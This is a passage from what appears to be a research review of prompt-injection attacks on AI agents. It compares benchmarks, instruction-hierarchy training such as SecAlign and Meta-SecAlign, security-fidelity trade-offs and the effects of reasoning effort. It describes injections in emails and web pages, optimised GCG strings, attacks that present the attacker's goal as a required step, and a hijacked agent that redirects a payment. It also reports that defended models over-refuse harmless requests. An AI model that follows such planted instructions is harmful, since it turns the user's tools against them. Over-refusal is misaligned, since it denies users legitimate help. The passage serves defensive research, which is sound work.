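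GPT-5's ranking can also change between benchmarks. In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, attacks on GPT-5 worked in 13% of tasks, the lowest rate among six leading models, which averaged 25%. In INFUSE, its attack success rate was above average. The benchmarks use different tasks, attacks and models, so these results don't contradict each other, but neither alone measures GPT-5's general vulnerability.

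### Separating ability from willingness

The most direct way to allow for ability is to ask the agent to do the attacker's task as an ordinary user request. AgentDojo makes this possible, because it can run the attacker's tasks on their own, as *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes. Let c be the share of those requests that the agent completes, and let a be the chance that it registers and adopts the same instruction when an attacker plants it. If the agent is equally good at the task in both situations, then

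ASR = a × c, and so a = ASR / c.

Suppose researchers test two agents on the same attacks and get these invented results:

| | Weaker agent | Stronger agent |
|---|---|---|
| Completes the attacker's task when the user requests it (c) | 20% | 90% |
| Completes it under attack (ASR) | 10% | 27% |
| Estimated chance of adopting the instruction (a) | 50% | 30% |

The stronger agent has almost three times the ASR, but it adopts injected instructions less often. Its higher ASR comes entirely from being better at the task. For someone choosing an agent today, the ASR still matters most, because it measures how often the attacker succeeds. The corrected figure matters for the question of whether better models are more likely to follow injected instructions. It also helps predict how the weaker agent's ASR would change with skill. If its c rose to 90% and it adopted injected instructions as often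 as it does now, its ASR would rise to 45%.

The correction can be wrong in either direction. An agent may refuse an openly harmful request from its user but accept the same action when an attacker presents it as a routine step. In that case c is too low and the estimate of a is too high, possibly above 100%. An agent under attack also has the user's task to do, which may make it worse at the attacker's task than when it had only that task to do. The estimate of a is then too low.

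Researchers also need to do the division separately for each attacker task. Suppose an agent always completes an easy task when asked but completes a hard one only 10% of the time. Under attack, it adopts the easy instruction 20% of the time and the hard one 80%. Its ASR is then 20% on the easy task and 8% on the hard one, for an average of 14%, while c averages 55%. Dividing the average ASR by the average c gives 25%, but dividing for each task first and then averaging gives the correct adoption rate of 50%. If the agent never completes a task when asked, the ASR for that task doesn't show how often it adopts the instruction.

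A test can also score the start of an attack separately from its completion, as WASP does. This avoids estimating the agent's ability, and it catches failures that a strict check of the final result would count as resistance. *Render Before Reading* (2026) gives an example from AgentDojo, where an agent that tries to send money to the attacker but enters the wrong account passes the strict security check. But this approach requires judging what counts as starting, and a language model used as the judge can make mistakes, as GPT-4o-mini did in INFUSE.

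Some researchers instead exclude runs that could be misleading. *MobileWorldSafety* (2026), which tests agents that operate phone apps, excludes runs in which the agent lacked the skill to reach the planted text. If an agent fails to reach the text in 40 of 100 runs and acts on the attack in 12 of the other 60, its ASR is 12 out of 60, or 20%, instead of 12%.

*SkillSafetyBench* (2026) also reports ASR for only the runs in which the agent fully completed the user's task. This excludes runs by agents too weak to do anything useful, but it also excludes hijacks that disrupted the user's task, and the number of those depends on the model and the attack. The same filter would discard most of the hijacks in *SkillHarm* (2026), where agents completed the user's task in only 48.1% of successful attacks of one type and 37.9% of another. It would discard few of those in *SIR* (2026), where agents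 completed the task in all 12 successful attacks on Claude Opus 4.8, 27 of the 30 on Claude Opus 4.6 and 14 of the 16 on Gemini 3.5 Flash.

Finally, researchers can try to change an agent's willingness without reducing its ability. Nguyen and colleagues tried this on five models, with 20 attacks and some of the tasks where agents were most vulnerable. They told each model to follow only the user's task, which they put in brackets, and repeated the reminder after every command. Mean ASR fell from 58.2% to 14.3%. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview, it fell by 68.6 percentage points while utility rose by 42.4 points. These changes are approximate because the runs with and without the rule didn't cover exactly the same tasks. But Gemini was clearly still able to work, which suggests that the attacks failed mainly because it adopted fewer of the injected instructions. The result for Gemma-3-12B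 is less clear. Its utility fell by 16.9 points under the same rule, so some of its apparent resistance may have come from doing less overall.

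## Training experiments that teach models whose instructions count

Training experiments show cause better than comparisons of finished models do. Researchers train copies of one model in different ways and attack every copy with the same injections. The copies share their size, design and pretraining, so if one has a much higher attack success rate, the extra training is the likely reason. The result applies only to that model and training recipe.

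### Before and after instruction tuning

According to the obedience hypothesis, ordinary instruction tuning makes a model easier to hijack, even if the training data contain no attacks. *Render Before Reading* tests this by comparing the base and instruction-tuned versions of four open models that can process both text and images. The researchers supplied the planted instructions either as text or as a picture of the text.

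| Model | ASR from text, base | ASR from text, tuned | ASR from images, base | ASR from images, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 9.5% | 26.2% | 0.0% | 11.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.4% | 69.0% | 0.0% | 4.8% |
| InternVL3.5-1B | 14.3% | 90.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 50.0% | 57.1% | 2.4% | 4.8% |

The tuned version was easier to hijack through text in all four comparisons, by 7 to 76 percentage points. Every figure is a multiple of 1/42, which suggests that each is based on only 42 cases. Attacks through images still rarely succeeded. The researchers think this is because instruction tuning consists almost entirely of written requests, while images mostly appear in training as things to describe, so models learn to follow instructions in text much more than in images.

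The tuned models had gone through their developers' full post-training, which may have included much besides instruction tuning. A base model may also fail to follow a planted instruction because it is bad at carrying out requests in general. A second experiment in the same paper reduces both problems. The researchers turned the prompts of an ordinary instruction-following dataset into images and trained three other models to follow them. The data contained no attacks, yet after this training, attacks delivered as images succeeded 13 to 19 percentage points more often.

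This is good evidence for the obedience hypothesis, because training on harmless instructions made the models more likely to follow an attacker's. But every picture in the training data contained a genuine request, and none was only material to work on, so the training also taught the models to treat pictures as a source of instructions.

Direct tests like these seem to be rare, and neither increased the amount of instruction tuning step by step. In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) could not afford to train models of different sizes with one complete recipe, so they compared three released Llama models instead. Llama 3.3 70B, which they rank as best at following instructions, had the highest attack success rate on every benchmark in the comparison. This also fits the obedience hypothesis, but Meta may have changed several things between those models.

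### Teaching a ranking of sources

If ordinary tuning teaches a model to follow instructions but not whose instructions to follow, different training data might teach it that. OpenAI researchers tried this in *The Instruction Hierarchy*. They ranked the developer's system message first, then the user's messages, the model's own earlier outputs and tool results. They generated training examples in which a lower-ranked instruction either agrees or conflicts with a higher-ranked one.

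The training examples in which instructions agree start with a request that has several parts, such as a 20-line poem in Spanish, and split it between messages. The system message might ask for a poem and the user might ask for Spanish. The model learned to produce the answer it would have given to the whole request, so these examples reward it for following lower-ranked instructions that fit the task.

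When instructions conflicted, the researchers trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one. If a user tries to turn a car-sales assistant into a gardening helper, the model should ignore the attempt, or refuse if it has no other way to proceed. For closed tasks such as translation, the researchers treated every instruction in the supplied text as text to process. In one example, the system message asks for the main verbs in a passage that contains a command, and the correct answer includes the command's verb.

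The training for indirect injection was stricter, because the researchers assumed that a model should never follow instructions in a web page. They used reinforcement learning to train a second model to write injections into search results, and trained the main model to give the answer it would have given without the injections.

The researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on hierarchy examples and compared it with a copy that had similar fine-tuning without them. Robustness improved on every main test, by up to 63%. It also improved by up to 34% on types of attack left out of the training, including injections through tools other than the browser. The two models scored similarly on general tests of knowledge and language. Describing the hierarchy in the system message, without the training, worked much less well.

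The main drawback was over-refusal, meaning the model ignored or refused legitimate requests. The trained model followed harmless lower-ranked instructions almost as often as the comparison copy on most tests, but did worse on two. One contained innocent questions about the system message, such as whether the model had a browser. The other contained harmless requests worded like attacks.

OpenAI's later work puts more weight on reinforcement learning. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, explain that a model can learn to refuse too much as a shortcut, and that failing to respect the ranking can be hard to distinguish from failing to follow instructions at all. Their training tasks have answers that a program can check, and an attacker generates new examples during training. On GPT-5-Mini, average robustness across 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Unsafe behaviour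 fell from 6.6% to 0.7% and helpfulness on general safety tests improved, with minimal loss of capability. This is further evidence against a fixed trade-off, although one of the injection tests was a static set that the trained model almost completely solved, so it can't show how the model would handle a persistent attacker.

*GPT-Red* (2026) addresses that weakness by training the attacker too. OpenAI trained an automated attacker through self-play, in which models improve by competing with each other, and then used the attacker to train GPT-5.6. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) builds training examples from pairs of conflicting text-processing instructions, running a small program for each instruction to get an exact right answer and an exact wrong one. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct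 Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the ranking to five levels and penalises serious violations more heavily.

### Separate channels for instructions and data

A simpler approach uses only two levels, instructions and data. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) describes standard instruction tuning as a core contributor to prompt injection, because it trains models to follow instructions anywhere in their input. In the StruQ system, the application submits the instruction and the data separately. A program joins them with reserved markers and removes any text in the data that imitates those markers.

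A model has to learn what the markers mean through training. The researchers instruction-tuned base models on a dataset in which some examples had an extra instruction in the data, and the correct answers to those examples followed only the real instruction. On Llama, the success rate of one automated attack fell from 97% to 9%, and every manual attack succeeded less than 2% of the time. The models remained about as useful on AlpacaEval, a test of general requests. Instruction tuning therefore doesn't have to produce a model that obeys everything it reads.

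However, GCG, an attack that uses the model's internals to search for a string of characters that makes it comply, still succeeded 58% of the time, down from 97%. Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, think StruQ is weak against GCG because it shows the model only the right answer. A language model can give an enormous number of answers, so making the right one more likely does little to make a particular wrong one less likely.

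SecAlign therefore trains on preference pairs. In one example, the instruction is to write a Python function and the data describe a test for prime numbers, followed by a planted question about dinosaurs. The preferred answer is the function, and the rejected answer is a reply about dinosaurs. Researchers can make such pairs automatically by inserting an instruction from one training example into another, since both already have answers. The training then minimises

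L = −log σ( β [ log( π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ) − log( π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ) ] ).

x is the attacked prompt, y⁺ the preferred answer and y⁻ the rejected one. π is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, and π₀ is the same probability for the original model. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets the weight given to departures from the original model. The loss falls as training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

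The researchers tested two instruction-tuned models on 208 prompts with a planted instruction to print a particular word. The strongest optimised attack succeeded against Mistral-7B in 89% of cases without a defence, 27% with StruQ and 1% with SecAlign. Against Llama 3 8B, it succeeded in 97%, 45% and 8% of cases, respectively. SecAlign did not reduce either model's score on general requests, while StruQ lowered Llama's by about 4.5 percentage points.

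SecAlign also worked better against optimised attacks when applied to these commercially tuned models than when applied to base models with simpler tuning. The researchers suspect that richer instruction tuning gives a model more potential to become secure, even if the model isn't noticeably more secure before SecAlign is applied. If so, good instruction following could make source tracking easier to teach.

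### A shortcut and its repair

These tests used short text tasks. When Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues applied SecAlign to Llama 3.3 70B and tested it as an agent on AgentDojo, the share of users' tasks it completed fell from 59.8% to 6.2%.

They traced much of the failure to the position of the planted instructions. SecAlign's training examples always put them at the end of the data, so the model could get the right answer by ignoring the last instruction in the prompt. In AgentDojo, the system message already contains several instructions, and the user's request comes after them. The model had learned to ignore instructions based on their position instead of their source, so it ignored the user's request and produced nothing.

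Meta-SecAlign changes training by putting about half of the planted instructions at the beginning of the data and using the original model's own answers as targets, so that the model doesn't also have to learn another model's style. The agent completed 15.5% of AgentDojo tasks when it was trained on these answers with every planted instruction at the end, and 84.5% when the position varied.

| Llama 3.3 70B | No defence | SecAlign | Meta-SecAlign |
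|---|---|---|---|
| General requests (AlpacaEval 2 win rate) | 44.2% | 38.7% | 44.7% |
| AgentDojo, utility without attack | 59.8% | 6.2% | 84.5% |
| WASP, utility without attack | 62.2% | 45.9% | 59.5% |
| AgentDojo, ASR | 14.7% | 0.0% | 1.9% |
| InjecAgent, ASR | 53.8% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| Harmless planted questions, ASR | 99.7% | 12.4% | 4.0% |
| Optimised attack (GCG), ASR | 98.1% | 53.8% | 47.1% |

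SecAlign's attack success rate of zero on AgentDojo is partly due to the model being poor at agent tasks. The Meta-SecAlign result is much better evidence that a model can track where instructions come from, because the agent still works. Its gain in utility over the undefended model is specific to Llama 3.3 70B, which often failed to produce a usable tool call or got stuck in loops before the training. On three other models, Meta-SecAlign lowered AgentDojo utility by one to two percentage points and cut the attack success rate to between 0.7% and 2.2%.

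In the row for harmless planted questions, which uses Zverev and colleagues' test, an attack succeeds if any of six wordings works. GPT-5 answered the planted question in 52.6% of cases and Gemini 3 Pro in 74.6%, although their attack success rates on AgentDojo were only 0.2% and 2.3%. Their developers may have aimed their defences mainly at harmful actions. A model can thus resist dangerous injections without having learned to ignore instructions in data in general.

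### How reliably models follow a ranking

*Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2026), presented at the AAAI conference, measures whether models put the developer's instructions above the user's. The researchers gave six models pairs of instructions that couldn't both be followed. For example, the system message might ask for at least ten sentences and the user for fewer than five. A program checked which instruction the answer followed, so the result didn't depend on a judge's opinion. The researchers combined 100 tasks with six kinds of conflict and tested each combination twice, swapping which instruction came from the system message and which from the user, for 1,200 test cases.

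The table's first column shows how often each model followed a single instruction when nothing conflicted with it. The next two columns show how often it followed the system message in a conflict, first with no special wording and then with a statement that the model must always follow that instruction. The last column averages over six settings, including longer prompts and prompts that repeat the task.

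| Model | One instruction, no conflict | Followed system message | Followed it when emphasised | Average in conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 86.4% | 10.1% | 11.8% | 9.6% |
| Llama 8B | 80.3% | 6.8% | 10.8% | 10.1% |
| Llama 70B | 89.9% | 14.2% | 31.7% | 16.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.2% | 20.3% | 32.6% | 29.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.4% | 42.7% | 49.4% | 45.8% |
| GPT-4o | 90.8% | 47.0% | 63.8% | 40.8% |

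All six models could follow each instruction on its own, so their failures when instructions conflicted came mostly from choosing the wrong one or trying to follow both. Qwen 7B and GPT-4o-mini were almost equally good at following single instructions but differed by 36 percentage points when instructions conflicted. A model's skill at carrying out instructions is therefore a poor predictor of whether it will follow the higher-ranked one in a conflict.

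The two OpenAI models did best, and Geng and colleagues think hierarchy training is a likely reason. When GPT-4o's answer pointed out a conflict between instructions, it followed the user's instruction in only 0.7% of cases, compared with 50.3% for Llama 8B. But GPT-4o pointed out just 12% of conflicts, and even with emphasis it followed the system message less than two thirds of the time.

Social cues such as job rank and expert consensus influenced models more than message roles did. Geng and colleagues put two conflicting instructions in the user's message and attributed one to a chief executive and the other to an intern, or one to 90% of experts and the other to a minority. Among answers that satisfied exactly one instruction, GPT-4o-mini followed the experts' instruction 77.8% of the time, but the system message's only 47.5% of the time. Qwen's figures were 65.8% and 14.4%. Models may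 have learned about such authority from pretraining text, and an attacker can claim that authority in a planted message.

The study has limited relevance to indirect injection because the user is also someone whose instructions the model should follow, and a request for a short answer isn't suspicious. The user's message also contains the task itself, which may make its instruction seem more relevant. The models, which date from 2024 or earlier, did not reliably follow the ranking even for simple formatting rules, but the results don't measure how often current agents follow instructions from third parties.

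### Obeying, ignoring and translating

A low attack success rate (ASR) can also hide a model's failure to process text that is part of its task. *The Hidden Cost of Prompt Injection Defense* (2026) gives the example of an assistant translating product reviews into Spanish. One sentence in the reviews tells the reader to disregard the other reviews and call the product terrible. The assistant could obey the sentence by writing only that the product is terrible, process it as data by translating it with the rest, or ignore it by leaving it out. An ordinary injection test counts both translating and omitting the sentence as successful defenses, although omitting it leaves the translation incomplete.

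*Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that distinguishes whether a model obeys planted text, processes it as data or ignores it. Its 1,168 examples cover translation, editing, counting and extracting names. In one, the task is to list the universities in a document, and the planted text is a question about which state Stanford is in. A model that answers "California" has obeyed the planted text, one that adds Stanford to the list has processed it as data, and one that lists only the other universities has ignored it.

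Security here is the share of outputs that don't obey the planted text, and fidelity is the share that don't ignore it. None of the 48 combinations of models, defences and reasoning settings did very well on both. Undefended Llama 3.3 70B had 96.5% fidelity but 47.8% security. Meta-SecAlign raised security to 99.3% and lowered fidelity to 71.0%. Among commercial models, Claude Opus 4.6 had 85.2% security and 67.7% fidelity, while Gemini 3 Flash had 63.4% security and 90.4% fidelity.

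This definition of fidelity overrates models that are easy to hijack. A model that answers the planted question instead of translating the text hasn't ignored the question, so its output can still count towards fidelity. The share of outputs that process the text as data is more informative. The rows below can add up to more than 100% because a model can translate a question and also answer it.

| Model and defence | Obeyed | Ignored | Processed as data |
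|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1% | 7.7% | 50.2% |
| with Meta-SecAlign | 0.7% | 26.1% | 67.0% |
| with ASIDE | 5.7% | 24.7% | 39.6% |
| with DefensiveTokens | 1.9% | 53.7% | 37.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52.2% | 3.5% | 57.1% |
| with Meta-SecAlign | 0.7% | 29.0% | 70.1% |

Meta-SecAlign made both Llama models process the text as data more often. DefensiveTokens, which adds a few specially optimised tokens to the prompt, achieved similar security on the smaller model, mainly by making it ignore the text. Among the examples that the undefended 8B model had obeyed, Hermon and colleagues found that the model correctly processed 54% and ignored 37% with Meta-SecAlign, compared with 27% and 60% with DefensiveTokens. That 37% accounts for about 18 of the 26 percentage points of ignored text under Meta-SecAlign, so most of the text the model ignores with this defence is text it would have obeyed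 without it.

Dropping text is still a drawback of this training. When the task was to edit a document, the 8B model with Meta-SecAlign ignored the planted text 53.5% of the time. Yet Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues found that the 70B version was much better than the original model at treating commands as text to rewrite. It correctly paraphrased 78.9% of 804 sentences, up from 19.8%. The paraphrase test gives the model only the command, so a model that ignores it has nothing to rewrite. In the editing test, the planted text interrupts a longer document, so a model can leave it out and still return something plausible.

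Training can recover much of this loss. Hermon and colleagues gave the 8B Meta-SecAlign model further preference training that ranked processing planted text as data above ignoring it, and ignoring it above obeying it. Although this training included no editing examples, the share of planted text that the model processed as data on editing tasks rose from 43.2% to 80.6%, and the share it obeyed fell from 1.1% to 0.7%. On 141 held-out examples of the other tasks, the model processed the planted text as data 90.8% of the time, ignored it the rest of the time, and never obeyed it. Most earlier training had never rewarded models for keeping the text, although the verb-listing example from OpenAI's hierarchy work did.

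### Whether a universal defence is impossible

An earlier abstract of the study, then titled *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs*, claimed to prove that "no universal defense exists" when harmless and hostile inputs overlap. The final paper makes the narrower claim that no fixed policy of keeping or dropping suspicious text is best for every application.

The argument starts with a system that finds a suspicious sentence and must either keep it or drop it. Let α be the probability that the sentence is unsafe, C_s the cost of a hijack and C_f the cost of losing harmless text. Keeping the sentence has an expected cost of αC_s, and dropping it has an expected cost of (1 − α)C_f. Dropping is better when

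α > C_f / (C_f + C_s).

Suppose α is 20%. If a missing sentence is nine times as bad as a hijack for a translation service, the threshold is 90% and the service should keep the sentence. If a hijack is 99 times as bad as a missing sentence for an agent that makes payments, the threshold is 1% and the agent should drop the sentence, so a single fixed rule can't be right for both.

This conclusion follows from the assumptions, but it doesn't rule out a model that is both secure and faithful. The calculation allows only two actions, while a model with good source tracking could also keep the sentence as data and give it no authority. If it could do that reliably, keeping the sentence would carry almost no risk of a hijack, and the translation service and the payment agent could use the same model. Hermon and colleagues acknowledge that real systems have such options. The argument also doesn't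 rule out a defence that takes into account how harmful each kind of error would be in the application.

The data don't show an unavoidable trade-off either. The result for 48 existing combinations reflects what developers had built so far, and the extra training already improved on it. In a smaller test with 252 agent scenarios, Gemini 3 Flash scored higher than undefended Llama 3.3 70B on both security (100% versus 72.2%) and fidelity (72.6% versus 44.0%).

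The argument is strongest when the prompt doesn't show who gave an instruction. For example, an agent following a wiki page for its user may be unable to tell who wrote an odd step. Better source tracking can't supply that missing information, so the agent has to weigh the risks or ask the user.

### Obedience and source tracking as separate skills

The experiments support the obedience hypothesis when training rewards following instructions without distinguishing their sources, but they count against its prediction of a necessary trade-off. On Llama 3.3 70B, Meta-SecAlign stopped nearly all the fixed attacks that had previously succeeded, while lowering scores on eight tests of ordinary ability by at most 2.7 percentage points. Developers can therefore train instruction-following and resistance to prompt injection largely separately, at least for models of this kind.

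Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues also varied the strength of the defence without retraining, by scaling up or down the adjustment that Meta-SecAlign's training made to the model's original weights. As they increased it, the average attack success rate fell steadily and average utility declined only slightly. A gradual response like this is harder to explain as an accident of one training run. But the utility average weights each test by its number of questions, so thousands of knowledge questions count for far more than AgentDojo's 97 tasks, where the original SecAlign reduced utility most.

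The models also learn something narrower than full source tracking. Meta-SecAlign relies on the application to label trusted and untrusted text correctly, and trains the model to ignore every instruction with the untrusted label. It doesn't teach the model to decide when a user has given a web page authority. GCG, an attack that requires access to the model's internals, still succeeded against the 70B model in 47.1% of cases. Attackers of commercial systems usually lack that access, but the result shows that the model retains a tendency to obey planted text, which a strong enough attack can bring out.

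## Tests of reasoning: thinking on or off, and more or less of it

Many current models let users turn thinking off or choose how much the model does, so researchers can run one model on the same attacks at several settings. The model's size and training stay the same, so only the thinking changes.

Thinking could protect a model by letting it check where an instruction came from before acting. After reading the stranger's email, an agent can restate the user's request, notice that it didn't include forwarding messages, and return to the summary. Without thinking, the agent's next output may be the harmful tool call.

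But thinking also adds text that influences everything the model writes afterwards. If the model mistakes the planted instruction for the user's early in its reasoning, its later reasoning builds on that mistake. An attacker can encourage this by presenting the injection as part of the user's task or by imitating the model's own thoughts. *I Think, Therefore I Attack* (2026) tested such imitations and found that the effect of labelling planted text as thinking depended on the model. Thinking may also help a model carry out an injected instruction it has already adopted, so it could raise or lower the attack success rate (ASR).

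### OpenAI's experiments with o1

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested two of OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. They asked for more or less reasoning to vary inference-time compute, the computation a model uses while producing an answer. They did not train the models against the attacks.

One experiment tested indirect prompt injection. The model received a factual question and a web page with the answer, but the researchers had planted instructions in the page to output a particular word instead. More planted instructions made the attack stronger. The attack success rate (ASR) fell as the model reasoned more, reaching zero in most settings. In a harder version, the model read a series of search results with the injection in the last one, and ASR approached zero beyond a certain amount of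 reasoning.

This attacker did not revise its instructions after a failure. Zaremba and colleagues tested an adaptive attacker on arithmetic problems, where the prompt told the model to ignore everything between two tags and the attacker could write anything between them. The attacker tried to get a specific wrong answer, such as the correct answer plus one, and had up to 25 tries per problem. More reasoning made this attack less successful too. However, the prompt marked the untrusted text and told the model how to treat it, and an email from a stranger would not come with those marks or instructions.

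Another attack on the arithmetic problems filled the space between the tags with examples of the wrong answer. When the attacker wanted seven times the correct answer, the attack failed at very low levels of reasoning, worked better with somewhat more, and failed again with a lot more. The researchers think that at very low levels the model lacked the computation to follow the attacker's pattern. If thinking improves competence before it improves source tracking, the attack's success should rise and then fall in this way, and here it does so within a single model.

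The same study also tested jailbreaks, in which the attacker is the user and wants content that the developer forbids, with more mixed results. Forty human testers needed an average of 11.0 attempts to break o1-preview at the lowest of five reasoning levels and 22.6 at the highest. But when an attacking program could freely rephrase harmful requests, extra reasoning hardly helped. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity, since a rephrased request may no longer clearly break a rule. The jailbreak results shouldn't count as evidence about injection, although an injection can also be ambiguous, for example when a user has asked the agent to follow the instructions on a web page.

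### When extra reasoning fails

According to Zaremba and colleagues, a model needs four things to respond safely: the ability to separate its input into parts, a rule for handling conflicts between them, knowledge of that rule, and the ability to apply it to unfamiliar cases. Their experiments show that reasoning helps with the last of these but don't address the first three, so they don't show whether thinking longer would help a model that has never learned to rank a web page below its user.

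An attacker can also interfere with the model's thinking. The researchers found a prompt that made the models reason less, and it worked well against o1-mini but less well against o1-preview. They point out that developers could monitor for unusually short reasoning.

At every setting except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the most reasoning than in cases with a typical amount. Zaremba and colleagues describe models getting stuck in unproductive loops, which an attacker might trigger on purpose. The long reasoning may not have caused these failures, because a confusing attack could produce both. Higher settings helped on average, but a model that happens to think for longer in a particular case is not necessarily safer.

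### Open models with a thinking budget

In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) ran similar tests on 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They gave each model a thinking budget of 100 to 16,000 tokens. If the model reached the limit, they made it answer immediately, and if it finished early, they prompted it to keep thinking.

Wu and colleagues tested injection with the dataset by Zverev and colleagues, in which the data contain a harmless extra request. They measured robustness as the share of these requests that the model ignored. Robustness generally rose with the thinking budget, from about 35% to about 75% for QwQ-32B. Wu and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to their prompts, which included a rule against following any other instructions in the data. With more thinking, the models were better at recognising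 and obeying this rule. Better instruction following therefore protected them, because the instruction they followed came from the developer. The result is weaker evidence about prompts that contain no such rule.

The result was different for harmful requests from users, as it was in OpenAI's study. Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of them whether it had 100 tokens for reasoning or 16,000.

The study's title refers to a test in which Wu and colleagues checked whether unwanted content appeared anywhere in the reasoning, whatever the final answer contained. The robustness of R1-Qwen-14B to injection fell from about 90% to below 20% as the reasoning budget grew. As with repeated attacks, small chances add up: if every token has even a small chance of being unwanted, long enough reasoning will almost certainly contain an unwanted one. But a model can write about a planted request, or even work out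 its answer, and then leave it out of the reply. Wu and colleagues accept that unwanted content in the reasoning matters little for injection, where the attacker usually cares about the final output. It matters more when the attacker wants a secret and can read the reasoning.

A model that can call tools while it thinks is at greater risk, because a harmful call has consequences even if the final answer is fine. On a test of such calls, the robustness of Phi-4-reason fell from 100% with a reasoning budget of 100 tokens to about 87% with 8,000. The test only simulated tool use, by telling the model in the prompt that it could write tool calls inside its reasoning. The perfect score may also partly reflect the small budget, since 100 tokens leave little room for any call.

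### Agents facing the same injection

More recent studies vary the thinking setting in agents that use tools. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, replayed attacked episodes from AgentDojo up to the point where the agent first reads the injection. They let the agent continue from there four or eight times, with thinking off and with thinking on. A run counted as hijacked if the agent took a harmful action using the attacker's details, such as an account number, even if it didn't fully achieve the attacker's goal.

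| Model | AgentDojo settings | ASR per run, thinking off | ASR per run, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | All four | 42% | 32% |
| Qwen3-14B | Banking | 94% | 69% |
| SmolLM3-3B | Banking and Slack | 13% | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Banking and Slack | 62% | 80% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B | Banking | 6% | 51% |

Thinking made both Qwen models more robust and two other models less so. Nemotron became so much more vulnerable that greater competence with tools may be part of the explanation, but it may also have become more likely to try to follow the injected instruction. All the episodes began with actions by Qwen3-8B with thinking off, so the other models had to continue work they hadn't started.

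The experiment also shows when the model decides on an action. For Qwen3-8B without thinking, 91% of the variation in outcomes was between different starting points, so the result was largely fixed once the model had read the injection. With thinking, the figure was 62%. The researchers then cut the reasoning off partway and had the model continue several times from the same point. In the banking tasks, the first 30% of the reasoning determined about a third of the remaining variation, and the first 70% determined almost two thirds. The reasoning therefore influences the decision.

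A model could discuss an injection in its reasoning and still follow it. In the banking cases where the attack succeeded in some runs and failed in others, most of the hijacked runs discussed the injection early in the reasoning, as did nearly half of the runs that resisted. In one case, the model mistook the planted instruction for a note from the user, went back and forth between the two tasks, and then redirected a scheduled payment to the attacker.

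A small test can easily mislead because results vary between runs. With thinking on, two runs from the same starting point could end differently in up to 35% of cases. In the travel setting, thinking lowered Qwen3-8B's ASR by 4.6 percentage points, but a comparison with one run per case would show an increase 14% of the time.

In *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (2026), thinking raised ASR on another Qwen model, Qwen-Flash, in seven of eight comparisons, which covered two attacks in four scenarios. For one attack, which relied on ordinary wording, ASR in the banking scenario rose from 33.3% to 66.0%. The paper concludes that thinking helped the model carry out complex injected goals but didn't help it detect them. A greater tendency to adopt the injected instructions would explain the increase equally well.

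### Low, medium and high effort

Switching thinking on is a bigger change than asking for more of it. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) varied the effort setting of GPT-5.6-Terra, a 2026 OpenAI model. Their attacker was a language model they had trained to write injections by rewarding it for successful attacks on a series of increasingly robust OpenAI models. It made ten attempts at each of 560 cases in AgentDyn, a benchmark of agent tasks.

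| Effort | ASR per attempt | Cases broken within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 19.4% | 48.4% |
| Medium | 18.3% | 45.0% |
| High | 17.6% | 43.6% |

More effort helped a little overall, but not in every part of the benchmark. On tasks involving GitHub, ASR per attempt was 30.6% at low effort and 31.4% at high effort. The largest improvement was in AgentDojo's Slack tasks, where ASR fell from 63.1% to 51.4%. The researchers did not retrain the attacker for each effort level, so an attacker trained against high effort might have narrowed the difference.

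Reasoning effort may have mattered so little because the trained attacker learned to keep the user's task and present its own goal as a required first step. A model that reasons carefully about the user's task could still accept that step unless it also checks whether the text describing it has any authority.

### Claude models with and without thinking

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) tests Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 with thinking on and off. Shade, an adaptive attack program from the security company Gray Swan, had 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios and 14 computer-use scenarios. Gray Swan used two versions of Shade for coding, the second trained for longer on more varied attacks. The rates below were measured without Anthropic's detectors for injected text.

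| Test | Model | ASR per attempt, thinking off | ASR per attempt, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | Opus 5 | 3.61% | 2.68% |
| Coding, earlier attacker | Sonnet 5 | 0.15% | 0.30% |
| Coding, stronger attacker | Opus 5 | 84.94% | 90.93% |
| Coding, stronger attacker | Sonnet 5 | 40.30% | 19.47% |
| Computer use | Opus 5 | 3.57% | 0.18% |
| Computer use | Sonnet 5 | 4.86% | 2.25% |

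Against the stronger coding attacker, thinking halved Sonnet 5's attack success rate but slightly raised Opus 5's. Against the earlier attacker, thinking raised Sonnet 5's rate and lowered Opus 5's. That increase for Sonnet 5 is too small to mean much, at about 12 successes without thinking and 24 with it in 8,000 attempts. Sonnet 5's improvement against the stronger attacker also looks smaller when counted by scenario, since the attacker broke all 40 scenarios without thinking and still broke 36 with it.

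The figures for Opus 5 are also harder to interpret because Anthropic's filters send some requests that resemble hacking to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the test with the earlier coding attacker, Opus 4.8 produced 57% of the valid responses attributed to Opus 5 and none of those attributed to Sonnet 5, so Sonnet 5 gives the cleaner comparison.

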